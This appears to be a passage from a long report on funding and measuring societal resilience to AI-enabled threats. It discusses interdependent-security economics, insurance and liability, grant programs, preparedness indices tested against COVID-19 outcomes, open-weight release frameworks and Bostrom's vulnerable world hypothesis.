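|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1 | $0.80 million | $0.99 million |
| 10 | $0.11 million | $0.90 million |
| 100 | Almost nothing | $0.37 million |

At 1%, the problem is serious only in large networks, but a hospital can easily have a hundred suppliers with some connection to its systems. The model also leaves out any added damage from a second break-in, which is roughly right when an attacker wipes a whole network. If each break-in costs another $100 million, protection is worth the full $1 million whatever the neighbors do.

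With two firms, a q of 20% and protection that costs $0.9 million, each firm pays $0.9 million if both buy protection and expects to lose $20.8 million if neither does. Yet a firm that expects its neighbor to stay unprotected would raise its own expected cost to $20.9 million by buying protection, so both may go without. If each firm promised to buy protection and believed the other's promise, both would buy it. If protection costs $1.5 million, promises are not enough, because each firm would rather stay unprotected even if its neighbor is protected. Each would still be about $19 million better off if something forced both to buy protection than if neither did.

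The paper's original example was airline baggage, where the effect levels off as more airlines join because a bomb can destroy only one plane. A computer virus copies itself, so every additional unprotected machine lowers the value of protecting the others. With vaccines, by contrast, each person has less reason to get vaccinated as more people do, so the problem is free-riding on other people's protection.

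In February 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments, through a server that did not require a second proof of identity. American hospitals depended on the company, and in an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 94% reported financial harm that spending on their own firewalls could not have prevented.

### Tipping a network toward protection

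A government may not have to pay for everyone's protection. Suppose 11 connected firms are all unprotected, q is 20%, and protection costs each of them $0.5 million. None will buy it, because it is worth only $0.11 million to each. If the government pays for seven firms, each of the other four has three unprotected neighbors. Protection is now worth $0.51 million to them, so they buy it themselves. Heal and Kunreuther show in *Interdependent Security: A General Model* that the smallest group whose protection would lead the rest to buy their own is also the cheapest to pay for. In a real network, that group would probably include the suppliers that everybody else depends on.

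A fine of just over $0.39 million on each unprotected firm would have the same effect in this example. It would also cost the government less than a subsidy, since no firm pays the fine once all of them comply. But someone has to check which firms are protected. According to Wharton Magazine, Kunreuther and Heal favor combining regulation, insurance and private inspectors, which would spare the government from inspecting every firm itself.

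### Weakest links and best shots

Where money does the most good depends on how individual efforts combine. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low island on which each landowner builds the dike along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so raising any other stretch doesn't help. By contrast, when several batteries fire at a missile headed for a city, the city is safe as long as the best battery hits the missile.

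| How efforts combine | Example in resilience | Where extra money helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: the lowest contribution counts | Organizations on a shared network | The members least able to protect themselves |
| Sum: all contributions count | Masks, clean air, food stocks | Wherever protection is cheapest |
| Best shot: the highest contribution counts | Designing a vaccine, or a patch for software everyone uses | One or a few very capable teams |

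Hirshleifer found that people neglect best-shot goods the most, because each person can wait for somebody else to do the work. They neglect weakest-link goods less, since an owner who skimps on the dike gets flooded too. This result assumes that every owner can afford a dike. A rural clinic with no security staff remains a weak link however strong its incentive to prevent an attack, and a large hospital that shares a network with it may get more protection from paying for the clinic's defenses than from improving its own.

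### Liability and insurance

A firm would have a much stronger reason to protect itself if it had to pay for infections it passed on. In the two-firm example, under Kunreuther and Heal's formula, protection would be worth (p + q) × L to a liable firm, or $21 million instead of $1 million. But proving where a loss came from is difficult. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, forensic experts needed months to identify the bag that had carried it. Few victims of a computer virus could afford a similar investigation.

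Contracts also protect software makers. Delta Air Lines put its losses from the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike maintained that their contract limited its liability to a few million. Delta sued, and in 2025 a Georgia judge allowed much of the case to proceed. A small customer with the same contract would probably not have sued. Makers therefore pay for only a small part of the losses their flaws cause, and they gain customers by releasing products early. However, unlimited liability could drive volunteers and small companies out of software that others rely on.

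A European Union directive that member states must apply from December 9, 2026 shifts some of the cost of software defects to software makers. It treats software as a product, and its maker can be liable for a defect even without negligence. But only individuals can claim, and only for harm such as injury, damaged property or the loss of personal data. A hospital that loses a week's income to a software flaw still has to rely on its contract with the supplier.

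Insurers could correct part of the problem by charging careless firms more. But an insurer pays for its own client's losses whoever caused them, so it can't offer much of a discount for protection when other firms may still infect that client. Kunreuther and Heal point out that a single insurer covering every firm could require all of them to protect themselves and lower everyone's premium in return, which competing insurers can't do.

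Insurers also avoid losses that strike many clients at once. If 1,000 clients each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the actual bill will be close to that. If one attack would hit every client, the insurer has a 1% chance of a $1 billion bill. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required cyber policies in its market to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. After the CrowdStrike failure, the analytics firm Parametrix estimated that large American companies had lost $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10% to 20%.

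Exclusions also lead to long disputes. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion after NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in 2017. Its insurers called the attack an act of war and refused to pay. Merck won in the New Jersey courts and settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. A water company could not wait that long for the money to replace its controllers. War exclusions would fit an attack by an AI agent acting without anyone's orders even less well.

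### What voters reward

Governments could make up for what firms leave undone, but voters give them little reason to. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county results in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness. The government spent roughly $3 billion a year on relief and $200 million on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

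The $15 estimate is uncertain, because places that received more preparedness money may have differed in other ways. The National Institute of Building Sciences later used engineering models instead of spending records and estimated that federal mitigation grants save about $6 per dollar, so neglecting preparedness would be expensive even at the lower figure.

Governments spend too little on resilience partly because a disaster may not occur during the term of the politician who prepared for it. A disaster with a 5% chance of occurring each year has an 81% chance of not occurring during a four-year term (0.95^4), which leaves that politician with nothing to show voters. Defenses against cyberattacks are even harder to notice, because a day with a failed attack looks the same to voters as a day without one. *Preventing Prevention* (Sean Gailmard and John Patty, 2019) argues that voters who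 can't tell useful precautions from waste or favors to contractors have good reason not to reward them. If so, published targets and independent audits could make preparedness more popular by giving voters a way to judge it.

### The many hands that resilience needs

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan blame part of the neglect of resilience on the weakness of the American state, where decades of added procedures and veto points have slowed ordinary policymaking. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to cooperate, and somebody to build early-warning systems and pass information to thousands of local bodies. The president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order, so restriction looks attractive partly because it is easier to carry out. Kapoor and Narayanan add that when they wrote, in May 2026, the federal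 government had taken no concrete action even on measures both camps supported, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

This account fits the United States better than countries where fewer institutions can block legislation. It also leaves out private underinvestment, since companies can buy hardware security keys without an act of Congress. Restrictions would soon face the same problem, because controls on chips also need inspectors, money and cooperation between agencies.

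### Whether visible harm brings investment

People may spend more on resilience once they have seen the damage. Earlier technologies give this some support, as laws followed dynamite attacks within a few years and Microsoft changed its defaults after repeated worms. But the effect can be brief. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), Justin Gallagher found that the number of flood insurance policies in American communities rose by about 9% after a flood, then returned to its old level within about nine years.

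Airlines did worse, even after the Lockerbie bombing. The bag containing the bomb started in Malta and changed planes in Frankfurt and London, and neither airport inspected it. According to Kunreuther and Heal, El Al was still the only airline screening transferred bags fourteen years later. The harm was highly visible, but each airline still faced the cost of screening alone while its rivals kept sending it unchecked bags.

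In the model, a shock may have so little effect because it can raise a firm's estimate of the risk from its neighbors as well as its direct risk. Suppose an attack elsewhere persuades the firm with ten unprotected neighbors that its direct risk is 5% instead of 1%. The value of protection rises from $0.11 million to $0.54 million, so the firm may spend more. But if the same attack also persuades the firm that each neighbor has a 30% chance of infecting it, the value falls back to $0.14 million. Publicity about attacks through suppliers may therefore discourage investment in protection.

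Governments also lose interest in preparing for disasters. In September 2021, during a pandemic that had killed more than 600,000 Americans, the White House proposed a $65 billion preparedness plan. Congress never funded the plan in full, though the administration later moved $5 billion of existing money into new vaccines and treatments. In April 2025, FEMA canceled its main grant program for protection against future disasters, and states sued to save it.

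So visible harm does bring money, but the money tends to come late, shrink early and go toward the last disaster. That may be tolerable for cyberattacks, which happen constantly, but it is a poor way to prepare for an engineered pandemic, because the first visible harm could be the catastrophe.

### What public programs have bought

Britain announced £8.5 million in 2024 for research on "systemic AI safety," meaning the safety of the institutions and infrastructure where AI is used. The AI Security Institute's first round offered £4 million to about 20 projects, up to £200,000 each. Grants of that size can pay for a small team to study a problem or build a prototype, but not for installing anything across a health service. A fair evaluation would therefore count how many of the projects an operator later adopted.

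The institute's own work on societal resilience has mostly produced measurements. Its researchers helped run experiments in which nearly 77,000 people discussed politics with chatbots. Methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Such findings help institutions assess a threat, but a separate body has to fund the response.

The American government has put far more into installing defenses. A 2021 law set aside $1 billion over four years for state and local cybersecurity. By August 2024, according to the Government Accountability Office, $172 million had reached 839 projects, such as new equipment and stronger logins. That was an average of about $205,000 per project, and only a sixth of the total had been distributed nearly three years after the law passed. The delay supports Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint that government is slow. The program's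 original authorization ended in September 2025, on the same day as federal funding for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns thousands of local governments, schools and public hospitals about attacks.

The best-measured program was a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which offered $29.5 million in prizes over two years for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. In the August 2025 final, the seven teams' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43, at an average cost of $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. Finalists released their systems as open source, so anyone can use them. Automated repair is a best-shot good, meaning that the best attempt determines how much everyone benefits, so it suits a prize that pays most for the best attempt. The contest could not measure whether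 a small utility would run the winning software.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The largest promise comes from the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, which expects to put a combined $25 billion into resilience and medical research in the years ahead. *Resilience in the age of AI*, by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, describes a program with four areas: protection against engineered pandemics, security for critical systems, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba wrote that the nonprofit was finalizing more than $130 million in grants.

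Much of the plan addresses real gaps. In biology, it prioritizes defenses that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. In cybersecurity, it favors organizations that can't afford to protect themselves, which is where extra money helps most on a shared network.

So far the foundation has spent little compared with what it owns. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations that year, according to the New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. For the OpenAI Foundation that would be over $8 billion, but it does not legally count as a private foundation. The $130 million for resilience is about 0.5% of the joint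 $25 billion and less than 0.1% of the foundation's assets.

The OpenAI Foundation's spending is rising quickly from a low base. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit business, according to tax filings cited by Fortune (2026). *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (Beaty, 2026) reports that the nonprofit granted $7.6 million in 2024. The Chinese news report *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (凤凰网, 2026) says that by December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. Those totals cover all its programs. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that much of the foundation's wealth is equity, not cash, so large grants may require it to sell shares.

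Outsiders can't yet judge what the resilience money has bought. In early October, the OpenAI Foundation's home page showed no list of the program's grantees, and its latest news of the program was still Zaremba's essay. By contrast, the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists the 163 nonprofits that share $50 million from another of its funds.

### A billion dollars in access

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI the company made a separate pledge of $1 billion in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), mostly as subsidized access to its cybersecurity models and products, with training and technical help. Water systems, electric grids, local governments and community banks get priority. The company wants defenders to use the money within six months, much faster than the federal grants. The pledge followed criticism of OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to The Straits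 Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), so in this case visible harm did bring investment within two months.

A credit for AI use is worth less than the same sum in cash. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that infrastructure operators have long lacked budget, staff and time. A model can help them find and repair flaws, but they can't spend the credit on an engineer to install a patch or on replacing a controller that no longer receives patches. If the $1 billion pledge were split among only the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States, each would get about $20,000 in services, well short of one technician's salary. The pledge may also cost OpenAI much less than $1 billion, depending on how far its prices exceed the cost of running the models.

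OpenAI has recognized the need for people as well as software. Its pilot with MS-ISAC, which lost its federal funding a year earlier, gives local governments and water systems access, training and hands-on help. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, the company has not disclosed how many organizations are in the first group. OpenAI had also offered up to $1 million in credits and assistance to the states and utilities affected by attacks on American water systems. It reports that teams used the help to write and check patches while the water kept running, which is encouraging, though OpenAI is describing the results of its own donation.

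An evaluation of credit programs would have to count how many systems were repaired rather than how many credits were used. In Project Glasswing, which Anthropic supports with credits, repairs have already fallen far behind the discovery of vulnerabilities. Kapoor and Narayanan consider Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but "insufficient on their own."

### When AI companies pay

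There is a fair case for taking AI companies' money. They profit from a technology that raises other people's security costs, and they know more than most donors about what their models can do. A water company that needs help this winter would be foolish to refuse it because it comes from an AI company.

The conflict of interest is still large. The OpenAI Foundation controls the company, owns equity in it and will receive more if the company's value reaches a set milestone (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). If researchers funded by the foundation discovered that an OpenAI model makes bank fraud much easier, publishing that result would serve the resilience program but might lower the value of the foundation's own assets. The conflict is greatest in the program's third area, where the foundation wants to support independent institutions that evaluate model safety. It is much smaller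 for grants for masks and air filters, because their results have little bearing on whether OpenAI should release a product.

Funders can influence research without giving orders. A Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) found that drug and device studies with industry sponsors reported favorable results about 27% more often than other studies. Grantees may also avoid questions that could cost them the next grant. In cybersecurity the pressure is more commercial. If a utility builds its defenses on free OpenAI tools, then when the subsidy ends it may have to start paying for the tools or rebuild its defenses.

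Britain faced a similar problem with gambling companies, which for years funded research and treatment of gambling harm through voluntary donations. In April 2025 it replaced the donations with a compulsory levy, and public bodies now decide how to spend the money. A similar levy on AI companies could pay for resilience. It would give operators steadier funding than a six-month pledge. However, it would not reach foreign developers that give their models away, and it would need political support, which preparedness rarely gets.

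### Smaller funds and STABL

Other funding connected to AI companies is much smaller. The AI Safety Fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients sharing just over $5 million, an average of about $450,000 each. One of them, the California Institute of Technology, is working on software to detect proteins that imitate dangerous ones. The Forum has the same conflict of interest as a single developer when its grantees test its members' models, though no one member controls the money.

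Some AI grants help people adopt AI rather than protect against its risks. The Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation are putting $50 million into helping cities use advanced AI in public services. Better services may give a city more capacity in an emergency. But any service that depends on an AI supplier can fail if the supplier does, so a careful program would set aside part of the grant for keeping services running without AI.

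Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations that has promised $500 million over five years, depends less on the AI industry. In September, Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10 million call for projects in which communities decide how AI is built, governed and used. Where a project needs a model, the call gives priority to open-weight ones. It covers education, work and culture, which affect how well society adapts over the long run, but it will not pay to secure infrastructure such as pumping stations.

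STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, aims to supply the research such funders need. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan launched the nonprofit on November 10, 2026. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available and call resilience the most neglected defense. They plan to measure particular benefits and harms of AI, test whether AI systems can do open-ended research, and propose ways to strengthen institutions. In a first round of those tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

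Research of this kind is a best-shot good, because one reliable study of which defenses work could improve every funder's choices. But researchers' strong prior views can bias it. The lab's founders have argued publicly that institutions will slow AI's effects, so their results will be most convincing if they invite researchers who expect much faster change to help design the tests. Because the lab is less than a month old, it can so far be judged only by its founders' earlier essays.

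## Measuring how prepared societies are

A government that pays for backups, respirators or security training wants to know whether they make the country safer. It can't wait for a catastrophe to find out, so researchers look for signs of preparedness they can measure beforehand, and often combine many of them into an index.

### Building an index

Researchers first define the capacity they care about, such as the ability to recover from a cyberattack. They can seldom observe it directly, so they choose proxies, such as the share of computers with current patches. They then put each proxy on a common scale, often 0 to 100, decide how much each should count, and add them up:

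score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is the country's result on one indicator, and each w is that indicator's weight. The weights add up to 1.

The choice of weights can decide which country ranks first. Suppose country A scores 90 for emergency plans and 40 for patching, while country B scores 60 and 65. With equal weights, A leads by 65 to 62.5. If patching counts for 60% of the total, B leads by 63 to 60. A combined score can also hide a weakness. If an attacker targets a country's weaker area, only the lower score matters, which is 40 for A and 60 for B. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that weights are hard to set when there is little data on past shocks, as with advanced AI.

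### A trial on Australia

Gandhi and colleagues' Societal Capacity Assessment Framework sorts indicators into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. For cyberattacks, the share of people who bank online indicates vulnerability, the rate at which organizations adopt patches indicates coping capacity, and the supply of newly trained security staff indicates adaptive capacity. A second set of indicators covers chemical and biological attacks. They considered adding loss of control but left it out because the definitions needed to assess it were still underdeveloped.

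They tested the framework on Australia using public data, but gave the country no total score because they had not defined adequate resilience or collected comparable figures for other countries. Many of their sources were rankings, which can show that Australia is ahead of other countries but not that it is ready. For example, Australia scored only 50% for its oversight of research that others could misuse, yet ranked second in the world. It does not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

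The cyber half was harder to fill in because no cybersecurity index published usable detail about its components. Gandhi and colleagues used Australia's 1.8 million developers on the code-sharing site GitHub as a stand-in for the number of security professionals, though most of these developers presumably do other work. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, placed Australia in the top tier of its cybersecurity index, but only 15% of Australian government entities met the required security practices in 2024.

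The trial still found specific weaknesses. Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Only two of six hospitals in a Queensland survey had held chemical or biological training in the previous year. A health minister can act on either finding without knowing the country's total score.

### What companies contribute

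Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*. A company adds to society's vulnerability when it spreads agents widely or lets them act without approval. It adds to coping capacity by giving customers a way to stop an agent, and to adaptive capacity by disclosing incidents or inviting outside testers. To try out the adapted framework's 16 indicators, the researchers searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages.

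The documents were strongest on resilience measures that also help sell products, such as security tools and identity controls for agents. They were weaker on commitments that could cost the company money, such as emergency shutdowns, public incident reports and remedies for people harmed by an agent.

The number of passages on a topic did not reliably indicate how strong the commitment was. Risk thresholds had the most passages, at 25, but Microsoft promises only "further review and mitigations" for a model that reaches the critical level and does not rule out deploying it. Another 15 passages concerned fixing errors, but "remediation" was mostly meant in the cybersecurity sense, and the passages contained no promise to compensate anyone.

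The method measures only what a company discloses, so it misses unpublished safeguards and cannot confirm that published ones exist. Simons and colleagues suggest checking whether companies with better coverage have fewer or milder incidents. Until somebody does, a good profile is not evidence that a company makes society safer.

### An index that faced a real pandemic

The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, just before COVID-19 appeared. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit developed it from 140 questions about each of 195 countries (Haider, Yavlinsky et al., 2020, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*). The United States ranked first with 83.5 points out of 100, and the average was 40.2.

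The scores matched outcomes poorly in the first comparisons with the pandemic. Haider and colleagues looked at reported deaths up to July 1, 2020, and found that countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per million. The correlation was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. After they adjusted for age and other differences, the score did not predict deaths. Each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with 10% more deaths.

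Reported deaths are a misleading measure because countries that test few people also count few deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports no clear relationship between the preparedness index and reported deaths. After corrections for missing data and age, each additional 10% on the index was associated with about 10% fewer deaths in the 300 days after a country's first case, a result at the edge of statistical significance.

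*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) compared countries' index scores with their excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. It divided each country's excess deaths by the number the country would have had if COVID-19 had killed each age group at the American rate. A country with 18,000 excess deaths, where American rates would have produced 10,000, has a ratio of 1.8, which was about the world average. Across 183 countries, higher index scores went with lower mortality. The correlation between scores and ratios was −0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation between countries. The relationship held after adjusting for national income.

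The association disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced their main estimates of excess deaths with those of the World Health Organization or The Economist. The GHS Index website notes that some of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, so they were partly judging their own organization's product, though they published the unfavorable results.

The choice of death estimates does not explain the whole disagreement. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) used data from the same institute as Ledesma's main estimates, but separated the infection rate from the share of infected people who died and adjusted for more background factors. Across 177 countries, preparedness scores had no meaningful association with either outcome. Higher trust between people, however, was associated with fewer infections. If this association is causal,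 raising trust in every country to at least Denmark's level would have cut infections by about 40%.

Wealth may account for much of what the index seemed to predict. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 59 countries in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*. Countries that scored higher on the index had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But the link was weaker among rich countries alone and among emerging economies alone, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant. Rich countries averaged 58 points and emerging economies 47, but rich countries also had many other advantages. These results do not prove that preparedness was useless, because a real effect is harder to detect in smaller groups.

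The link between preparedness scores and pandemic deaths also varies by period and place. In the larger European Union countries and Britain, Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between scores and death rates was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. According to a briefing from PHCC, a New Zealand public health organization, higher scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality outside islands but had no meaningful relationship with it on islands, several of which kept the virus out for long periods by closing their borders. Together, the studies support at most a modest link, too weak to forecast how any one country will do.

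### Capacity on paper and capacity in use

The United States ranked first in the index but had only the 41st-lowest mortality ratio among the 57 high-income countries that Ledesma and colleagues studied. They blame a fragmented response: states adopted different measures, early rules slowed the spread of testing, and officials gave mixed messages. The country had laboratories and experts but used them badly. A country that uses only half of a large capacity can achieve less than one that uses most of a smaller capacity.

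The index category that best predicted mortality covers a country's general political and social conditions and includes little about disease. It was the only category linked to lower mortality under all three sets of death estimates. One of its components, government effectiveness, had a correlation of −0.60 with the mortality ratio in the main analysis. The correlation for having exercised response plans was −0.12, which could easily have been chance. This doesn't show that exercises are worthless, because asking whether a country has held one doesn't measure whether it acted on the lessons. Britain would get credit for its 2016 influenza exercise, even though the government had carried out few of the recommendations by the time COVID-19 arrived.

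These results matter for AI because Gandhi and colleagues relied on the same health index for much of the biological half of their Australian trial. Australia had one of the four lowest mortality ratios among rich countries, but it could close its borders to travelers, and no country can keep out a model that people have already downloaded. An AI index would probably gain more from evidence of how quickly agencies act together than from another question about whether plans exist.

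### Measuring performance directly

Other methods observe performance or ask people to forecast it.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test | Whether an organization has enough money, staff or spare parts for a chosen scenario | How it would cope with a scenario that nobody chose |
| Attack simulation | Whether skilled testers can break in, and whether staff notice | How untested organizations would do |
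| Time to patch | How quickly an organization repairs known flaws | How many flaws it has missed or will never repair |
| Time to restore | How long recovery takes in a rehearsal | How long it takes when many victims need the same engineers |
| Expert survey | What informed people expect | Whether they are right |

Passing a stress test can create false confidence. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed the European Union's test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October. The test measured whether banks had enough capital to absorb losses, but Dexia ran short of funding. An AI stress test could fail in the same way if it checked a hospital's backups but assumed the hospital's cloud supplier would keep working.

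Attack simulations are harder to pass with paperwork alone, because testers try to break into the real systems. They are also expensive, and their results go out of date. EU law requires the most important financial firms to undergo one at least every three years. Several generations of AI models can appear in that time, so a firm that kept out testers in the first year may not keep out attackers with better tools in the third.

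The average time to patch usually leaves out flaws that are still open. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches put the median time to repair certain flaws in internet-facing equipment at 32 days, but organizations had fully repaired only about 54% of them during the year. The share still open after a fixed period, such as a week or a month, is therefore a better measure. Time to restore, measured in a rehearsal, can be used directly in earthquake engineers' measure of lost performance, provided the rehearsal covers the whole service and not just one server.

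Expert surveys can cover harms that nobody has learned to measure, but they are the weakest evidence of actual preparedness. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, describes a large survey of experts. In it, 82% of respondents expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years. When asked how resilient most people would be in adjusting to AI's role in everyday life, 10% chose "very," 43% "somewhat," 36% "a little" and 9% "not at all." Many wrote essays calling for institutions to lead the response instead of leaving individuals to cope.

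The center invited more than 4,000 people, and 386 responded to at least part of the survey, according to its *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* (2026). The sample was not random, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages do not represent experts in general. In addition, the question was about how ordinary people would adjust, so a respondent who expected them to adjust well could still think the water supply was badly protected.

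In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues judge current resilience efforts uneven and largely untested. A national average would hide that unevenness, including which hospitals and towns are least protected. Without tests, officials would not know which defenses work, even in a country that has many.

### Using resilience to decide on a release

Developers could use such measurements when they decide whether to release a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) proposes a way to do this for open-weight models. Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI develops the GLM models.

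Their framework considers where people will use a model, who might misuse it, what it can do once someone has removed its safeguards, and how resilient society is. The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds what society can absorb, so the same model might be too dangerous this year and acceptable after hospitals have repaired their software. Developers place each model in one of three zones:

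- Green: they publish the weights.
- Yellow: they release the model in stages or only to vetted users.
- Red: they suspend the release.

Z.AI treated GLM-5.3 much like a yellow-zone model. Vetted security partners tested it first, then other users got access through Z.AI's servers, and finally the company published the weights.

The framework is right that capability alone does not determine harm, and that open weights can raise resilience by giving defenders a tool they can run and adapt themselves. But it refers to the resilience of "the receiving society," and published weights reach every society at once. If one country can absorb the risk and another can't, the release still endangers the second. The weights also remain available after conditions change, for example if a government later cuts its cybersecurity staff.

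Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its model on its own servers could set stricter safeguards where resilience is low. For cyberattacks, though, the victim's location matters more than the user's. A criminal in a well-defended country, where the safeguards would be looser, could use the model to attack a clinic in a poorly defended one. The stricter safeguards in the second country may also keep local technicians from using the model to repair the clinic's software.

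Once a release depends on a resilience score, people have a reason to inflate it. The framework calls for an overall judgment instead of a separate test for each factor. That is sensible given how poor the data are, but it leaves a lot of discretion to developers, who want to release their models. Governments may also want high scores, to attract investment or get early access to models. Writing an emergency plan is a cheaper way to raise a score than replacing old industrial controllers. The World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking of countries' business rules is a precedent. The bank ended it in 2021, after investigators found that staff had changed data in ways that improved China's position.

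Test results are harder to fake than plans, especially if independent testers choose hospitals and utilities at random and publish what they find. Developers could also state before a release which defenses they are counting on, so that outsiders can check whether those defenses exist. Even then, evidence of weak defenses should count more than evidence of strong ones. If most hospitals in a random sample fail an attack simulation, there is good reason to delay a model that can break into hospital networks. A high national preparedness score is a much weaker reason to release such a model's weights, because the pandemic showed how little these scores can reveal about performance, and nobody can withdraw the weights if the score turns out to be wrong.

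## Catastrophic, fast and irreversible threats

A wrong preparedness score is tolerable if society survives the attack that exposes the error. Defenses against fraud and ransomware can improve after an attack, because victims recover and others learn from their losses. An engineered pandemic, or an AI system that people can't switch off, might not leave society a chance to recover and learn.

### What recovery requires

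Resilience depends on three conditions. After the damage, society must still have enough people, power, food and government to carry out repairs. People need time to respond before the damage becomes permanent, and a chance to learn before the next shock. The 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service met all three conditions. The rest of the country kept working, technicians could spend four months on repairs, and other health services could study what had gone wrong.

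If an attack might leave no functioning society, a low risk per attempt can still add up to a high total. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of an outcome from which nobody recovers. The chance of avoiding that outcome through n independent attempts is:

(1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of causing disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster over 1,000 attempts is 37%. Cutting the risk per attempt tenfold raises that to 90%. But if cheaper AI also multiplies the number of attempts tenfold, the chance falls back to 37%.

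If the risk per attempt stays constant, repeated attempts eventually make a disaster nearly certain. With 100 attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of causing the disaster, the chance of avoiding it for 50 years is only 0.7%. If defenders instead halve the risk per attempt every year, the chance of never suffering the disaster is about 82%, because the yearly risks shrink fast enough to add up to a small total. Defenders therefore have to keep improving, and since they can't learn from the disaster itself, they have to learn from failed attempts, near misses and drills.

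### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks nobody has drawn one yet because of luck rather than caution.

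He illustrates the idea with nuclear weapons. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but he imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but students dismissed from their physics courses would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed, and only with informants, police raids and constant monitoring.

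Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and countries can't reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

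Bostrom concludes that a general defense against black balls that let individuals cause mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, in some cases before the invention appears. More targeted measures could protect against some of them. For example, a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA, so that nobody else needed to own a machine that makes it. Bostrom also wants governments to use peaceful periods to build better ways of settling disputes, because a weapon that rewards striking first could be a black ball too.

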